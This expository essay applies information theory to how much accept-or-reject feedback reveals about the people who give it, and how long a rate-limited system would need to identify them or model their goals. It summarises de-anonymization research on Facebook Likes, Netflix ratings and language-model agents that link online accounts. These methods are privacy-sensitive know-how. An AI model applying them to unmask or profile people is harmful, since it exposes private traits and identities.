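Identifying the person behind a set of responses takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000) if each of the world's roughly 8 billion people is equally likely. That requires at least 33 accept-or-reject responses, or about 33,000 if each carries 0.001 bits.

In practice, 33 bits may not be enough to identify someone. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) points out that the figure assumes every combination of known details is equally common. In reality, some combinations are more common than others. If four people share the same details, a guess about any of them has only a one in four chance of being right. In the paper's model of the world's population, details that carry 40 bits on average could identify 99% of people or only 45%. The lower figure applies when a huge number of rare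 combinations raises the average while many people still share common ones.

Predicting whether a planner will accept the next plan may require no information about that planner. If 90% of planners accept a certain plan, always predicting "accept" is right 90% of the time. If planners split evenly, the same accuracy requires at least 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits about the planner. The amount needed for many predictions depends on how the plans are related. If a single preference for rail decides a thousand verdicts, 0.53 bits about that preference is enough to predict all of them with 90% accuracy, whereas verdicts that depend on a thousand unrelated preferences would require 530 bits.

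Undisclosed traits often take little information to infer. A yes-or-no fact holds at most 1 bit, and a rare trait holds less because "no" is already a good guess. If 4% of people have a trait, determining for certain whether a given person has it takes 0.24 bits on average.

Predicting a person's choices in unfamiliar situations takes the most information. Suppose that a flood forces the planner to decide which districts to evacuate first, and that the decision depends on ten numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Knowing one of them to within 0.5 narrows it to a tenth of its range, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all ten take about 33 bits. A thousand such numbers would take about 3,300 bits. If the planner's verdicts on transit plans don't depend on some of these numbers, those verdicts can't reveal them, no matter how many the system collects. Other people's responses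 can fill part of the gap. If nearly every planner would evacuate the hospitals first, the system can predict that this planner would too without having information about them in particular.

### What Fano's inequality rules out

*Fano's inequality* turns a number of bits into a minimum error rate. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2016), in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds*, give the standard version, for a guess among N equally likely possibilities. With information measured in bits, it is

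error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N,

where I is the mutual information between the data and the right answer. If a system has 10 bits of information about which of 8 billion people it is dealing with, the error rate is at least 1 − 11/33, or about 67%. No method of analysis, however clever, could name the right person more than a third of the time. Being right 99% of the time takes at least 31.6 bits.

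The inequality applies to an average across people. A system that identified 30% of people with certainty and had almost no information about the rest would also average about 10 bits per person. A developer who guarantees an average of 10 bits therefore guarantees nothing to any particular planner.

Chen and colleagues also prove a general version for guesses that only have to be close enough. It replaces log₂ N with log₂(1/p), where p is the best chance of a close enough guess without any data. For the ten numbers in the flood example, p is one in 10 billion and log₂(1/p) is 33.2. A system with 10 bits of information about the numbers would get all ten to within 0.5 at most a third of the time.

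Fano's inequality does not guarantee that small secrets stay hidden. For a secret with two possible values, log₂ N is 1, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of −I, which rules out nothing. A limit of 10 bits might keep a system from identifying a planner, but the system could still learn several of these two-value secrets.

### Why the number of bits does not identify the facts

It takes about 33 bits to single out one person in 8 billion, and about 33 bits to describe ten goals to within a tenth of their range. A system could have someone's passport number, which identifies them, and still have very little information about what they want. It could also have a precise description of their goals without their name. Another 33 bits could hold the answers to 33 unrelated yes-or-no questions, or the value of a single goal to ten decimal digits. A limit on the number of bits applies equally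 to all of these, so a developer who wants to protect a particular fact has to protect it directly.

Some bits are also more useful than others because they give access to further information. Once a system has identified a person, it may be able to look up records that hold far more than 33 bits about them. The per-interaction limit doesn't apply to those records because the system doesn't get the information in them from its interactions.

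### What Facebook Likes revealed

The best-known evidence on undisclosed traits comes from Facebook Likes, which people use to show approval of things such as bands, films and slogans. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed that Likes could predict sexual orientation, religious and political views, and personality.

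Kosinski and colleagues recruited 58,466 volunteers in the United States through a Facebook application. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, spread over 55,814 items. The researchers reduced the table of volunteers and their Likes to 100 dimensions, much like the low-rank models of film ratings. They used these dimensions to predict each attribute, and tested the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting.

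For attributes with two values, they reported how often the model, given one person from each group, could tell which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Groups | Correctly told apart |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Parents separated or together until the user was 21 | 60% |

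Fewer than 5% of the users in the gay group had Liked explicitly gay pages, so most of the model's predictions relied on many weak signals, such as a Like for Britney Spears. A planner who takes care to hide a fact could still reveal it through verdicts that seem unrelated to it.

However, these percentages overstate how well the model would pick people out of a crowd. Only 4.3% of the men were in the gay group. If the model's scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that catches half of the gay men would also catch about 5% of the straight men. Because there were 22 times as many straight men, about two-thirds of the men above the cut-off would be straight. The volunteers were also young (25.6 on average) and had chosen to install an app about personality.

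For attributes measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation r between predicted and actual values. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait of openness and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. If the two values have a joint bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of r is worth

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits. That is 0.60 bits for age and 0.15 bits for openness. The openness result sounds more impressive when compared with a questionnaire, because people who took the same personality test twice had scores that correlated at only 0.50.

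Among 500 people who had at least 300 Likes, one randomly chosen Like gave better predictions than guessing, and each further Like improved accuracy less than the one before. The growth laws for a fixed set of quantities would lead us to expect these shrinking gains.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared personality judgements made by a model from Facebook Likes with those made by people who knew the person. They used a sample of 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. They found that the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, an article about the study for general readers, the model needed 10 Likes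 to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the friends. They answered a questionnaire with only 10 items, and short questionnaires are less reliable, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Accuracy was also measured against the volunteers' own view of themselves, though the model predicted some outcomes, such as substance use and political attitudes, better than friends could.

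A correlation of 0.56 corresponds to only 0.27 bits of information. If it applied to each of the five traits in the questionnaire and the traits were unrelated, the model's predictions would provide about 1.4 bits of information about a volunteer's personality. The model could therefore describe someone's personality better than their friends could, by this measure, with less than a twentieth of the information needed to identify them.

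Later research suggests that these results were better than typical. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, with correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. These correspond to between 0.06 and 0.13 bits per trait. Another meta-analysis it cites found an average correlation of about 0.3. The method also works for traits other than personality. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43.

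### Finding a person from a few film ratings

The Netflix ratings that Koren analysed did not include customers' names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone must know about a customer to find that customer's record. The data covered 480,189 people, so picking out one of them takes about 19 bits of information.

Their method compares the known ratings with every record and gives more weight to rarely rated films. It declares a match only if the best record is well ahead of the second best. Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. After two such ratings, around 3 of the 19 bits were still missing on average.

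Two ratings can supply so many bits because each one reflects a choice from a large catalogue. The choice of one film out of 17,770 could carry at most 14 bits, the rating of one to five stars another 2.3, and the week in which it was given, out of six years, another 8.3. The real amount was much lower because people tend to watch the same popular films, but it was still about 8 bits per rating. The same task would take at least 19 accept-or-reject responses to plans that the system chose, and more unless each response split the remaining candidates in half.

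Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved that a larger population offers little protection. Suppose every other record matches at most half of the entries in the target's record. A wrong record then matches m randomly chosen entries with probability at most 1/2ᵐ, so the expected number of false matches among N records is at most N/2ᵐ. Keeping this below 0.01 takes 26 entries for the Netflix data and 40 for 8 billion people. The assumption is fairly realistic, since most Netflix customers had nobody else in the data with a similarity score above 0.5.

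The practical demonstration was much smaller than these results suggest. To comply with the terms of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a site where people rate films publicly, the researchers took ratings from only a few dozen of its users. They found convincing matches for two, whose Netflix records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidates. They could not confirm either match, and they state that the test does not show what share of IMDb users could be identified. They then guessed one user's politics and religious views from his ratings of particular films, but could not check those guesses either.

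Netflix had argued that customers' privacy was safe because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data. The researchers removed records and showed that their method usually detected when the target person's record was missing. They also found two acquaintances in the data and compared the released ratings with the originals. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

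### Language models that link records

These older methods needed tidy tables of ratings, but Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, worked from ordinary posts. They used language models to extract revealing details, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. In one test they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They set the method to guess only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be right. It then found 45.1% of the accounts, while a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method found 0.1%.

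Another test used data closer to responses about likes and dislikes. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 people who had discussed films both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They tried to match each person's posts in the large forum to their posts in the others, using only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At a setting where 90% of its guesses were right, the method correctly matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. It matched 8.5% of the whole group, nearly half of whom had mentioned only one film in both places.

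The quality of the clues probably explains most of the large difference between the Reddit and Netflix results. Narayanan and Shmatikov took their clues from the record they were looking for and then added errors. On Reddit, a language model had to estimate each rating from what someone wrote, and people may have discussed the same film months apart. Information about a person's tastes helps identify them only if the same tastes show up in another record.

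Lermen and colleagues warn that their tests probably overestimate how many people the method would identify in practice. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they may not have cared about anonymity, and the two halves of one Reddit user's posts are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. In a more realistic test, a language model agent with web search tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those identifications correct, though they could not fully verify them. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, so the biggest change is the cost, which was between $1 and $4 per profile for the agent.

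*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested language model agents on the Netflix data. For each target, the researchers drew two to eight ratings, changed half of them by one star on average and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. A strong agent could match the purpose-built method, even with few ratings. But the agents searched pools of only 1,000 customers, where finding someone takes 10 bits of information instead of the 19 needed for the full dataset.

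Results from small pools can be misleading. Using the scaling law, Rocher and colleagues forecast that a method that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. They also found that simple curves, including straight lines on a logarithmic scale, often give badly wrong forecasts. Lermen and colleagues found that their LinkedIn method, with 90% of its guesses right, identified 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of 89,000. They used a straight line on a logarithmic scale to predict that it would still identify 27% in a pool of 100 million, so that figure is less reliable than their measurements.

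Some kinds of data still identify people in very large populations. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of location data to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. They could prove only that the share was at least 22% with four points and 87% with five. *Expanding the attack surface* found that identification accuracy also falls only slowly as the number of people grows for grocery purchases, which are closer to preferences than locations are.

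### Verdicts on proofs and circuit designs

People Like, rate and buy many different kinds of things, for personal reasons. A system meant to work without models of people would more likely collect verdicts on proofs, circuit designs or transit plans. None of these studies of Likes, ratings, posts, purchases or locations measured how much such verdicts reveal about the people who give them, so their numbers do not apply to those verdicts.

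A verdict on an AI output probably reveals less about a person than a Like does. A Like is a choice among tens of thousands of items and could carry up to 15.8 bits in Kosinski and colleagues' data, whereas a verdict on an item that the system selected carries at most 1 bit. Competent reviewers also tend to agree about whether a proof is valid. If the system can predict from the proof alone that a reviewer is 99% likely to accept it, the verdict carries at most 0.08 bits about the reviewer. Singling someone out among 8 billion people would then take at least 400 verdicts, even if every disagreement between reviewers reflected their goals rather than carelessness.

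But even a narrow domain can contain personal information. Reviewers may differ in how much detail they expect from a proof, or in how much risk they tolerate in a circuit. If they choose which problems to submit, their choices may reveal their employer or their plans. In Kosinski and colleagues' data, liking curly fries was a weak signal of intelligence for no obvious reason, which suggests caution about ruling out connections in advance.

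To measure how much accept-or-reject verdicts reveal about individuals, a company could collect verdicts from a few hundred reviewers, fit a model to half of each person's verdicts, and test whether the model can match the other half to the right person. If the model does no better than chance with thousands of verdicts from each person, the verdicts probably carry little information about individuals. The test would not detect habits that all reviewers share.

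### What the "any nonzero rate" claim assumes

The claim that any nonzero rate is eventually enough is usually right for a single yes-or-no preference that affects every response. For anything more detailed, the claim depends on several premises that can fail.

Building a detailed model requires the person's goals to stay stable. If they drift while information arrives slowly, the model will always have some error, however many responses the system collects at that pace, and most of the information it gathers will describe goals the person used to have.

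The responses also have to distinguish the goals that matter. Otherwise the system could predict acceptances very well and still fail in an unfamiliar situation such as the flood.

If a person's responses share a hidden error, the system eventually stops learning what the person wants, even if it keeps learning what they approve of.

Someone also has to keep the responses, or a model trained on them, and link those that come from the same person. Suppose a planner gives 50 responses a day at 0.001 bits each, and the company deletes everything at midnight without training on it. The system never has more than 0.05 bits about that planner. If the company instead removed only the names and the records contained nothing but these responses, linking them later would be unrealistic, because telling one planner from a million others takes about 20 bits and a day's responses carry 0.05. If the records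 also include what planners typed, Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that removing names may not prevent linking.

A further premise is that the information per response doesn't shrink too quickly. If it shrinks as fast as b/i², the total stays finite. If a fixed set of numbers describes the goals, the total keeps growing, but each additional bit takes more responses than the last.

Finally, the person has to live long enough, and "eventually" can hide a very long time.

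### How long the wait is

At 50 responses a day and 0.001 bits each, a system gains at most

50 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 18 bits a year.

The table gives the shortest possible wait for several kinds of detail, both at this pace and for the planner who reviews three plans a week under the same limit.

| What the system has to learn | Bits | 50 responses a day | 3 responses a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evenly split yes-or-no fact, with 90% accuracy | 0.53 | 11 days | 3.4 years |
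| Which of 8 billion people this is | 33 | 1.8 years | 210 years |
| Ten goals, each to within a tenth of its range | 33 | 1.8 years | 210 years |
| A thousand unrelated goals, to the same precision | 3,300 | 180 years | 21,000 years |

These waits assume that every response contributes a full 0.001 bits of new, relevant information. Real waits are longer. Suppose the planner prefers either rail or buses, and each verdict matches this preference 51.9% of the time, which is worth 0.001 bits. A system that goes with the majority of verdicts needs about 1,200 of them to be right 90% of the time, which takes 24 days instead of 11. Reaching 99% takes about 78 days.

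For ten goals the difference is much greater. Suppose that the system's uncertainty about each of ten numbers is bell-shaped, and that the first response carries 0.001 bits in total. If every response has the same Fisher information for each number, n responses carry

5 log₂(1 + n/7,200) bits.

After 1.8 years the planner has given 33,000 responses, and they provide a total of about 12 bits of information instead of 33. Reaching 33 bits, enough to cut the typical error on each number tenfold, takes about 710,000 responses, or 39 years. The planner's goals would have to stay the same throughout.

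A person who gives 50 responses a day for 60 years would provide at most about 1,100 bits under the limit. A model of a thousand unrelated goals would need three times as much, so under these assumptions the system could never complete one from that person's responses alone.

Other people are one such source, so the long waits apply only to learning what makes one planner different from the rest. Under the same limit, a million planners could together provide up to 50,000 bits a day about what they have in common.
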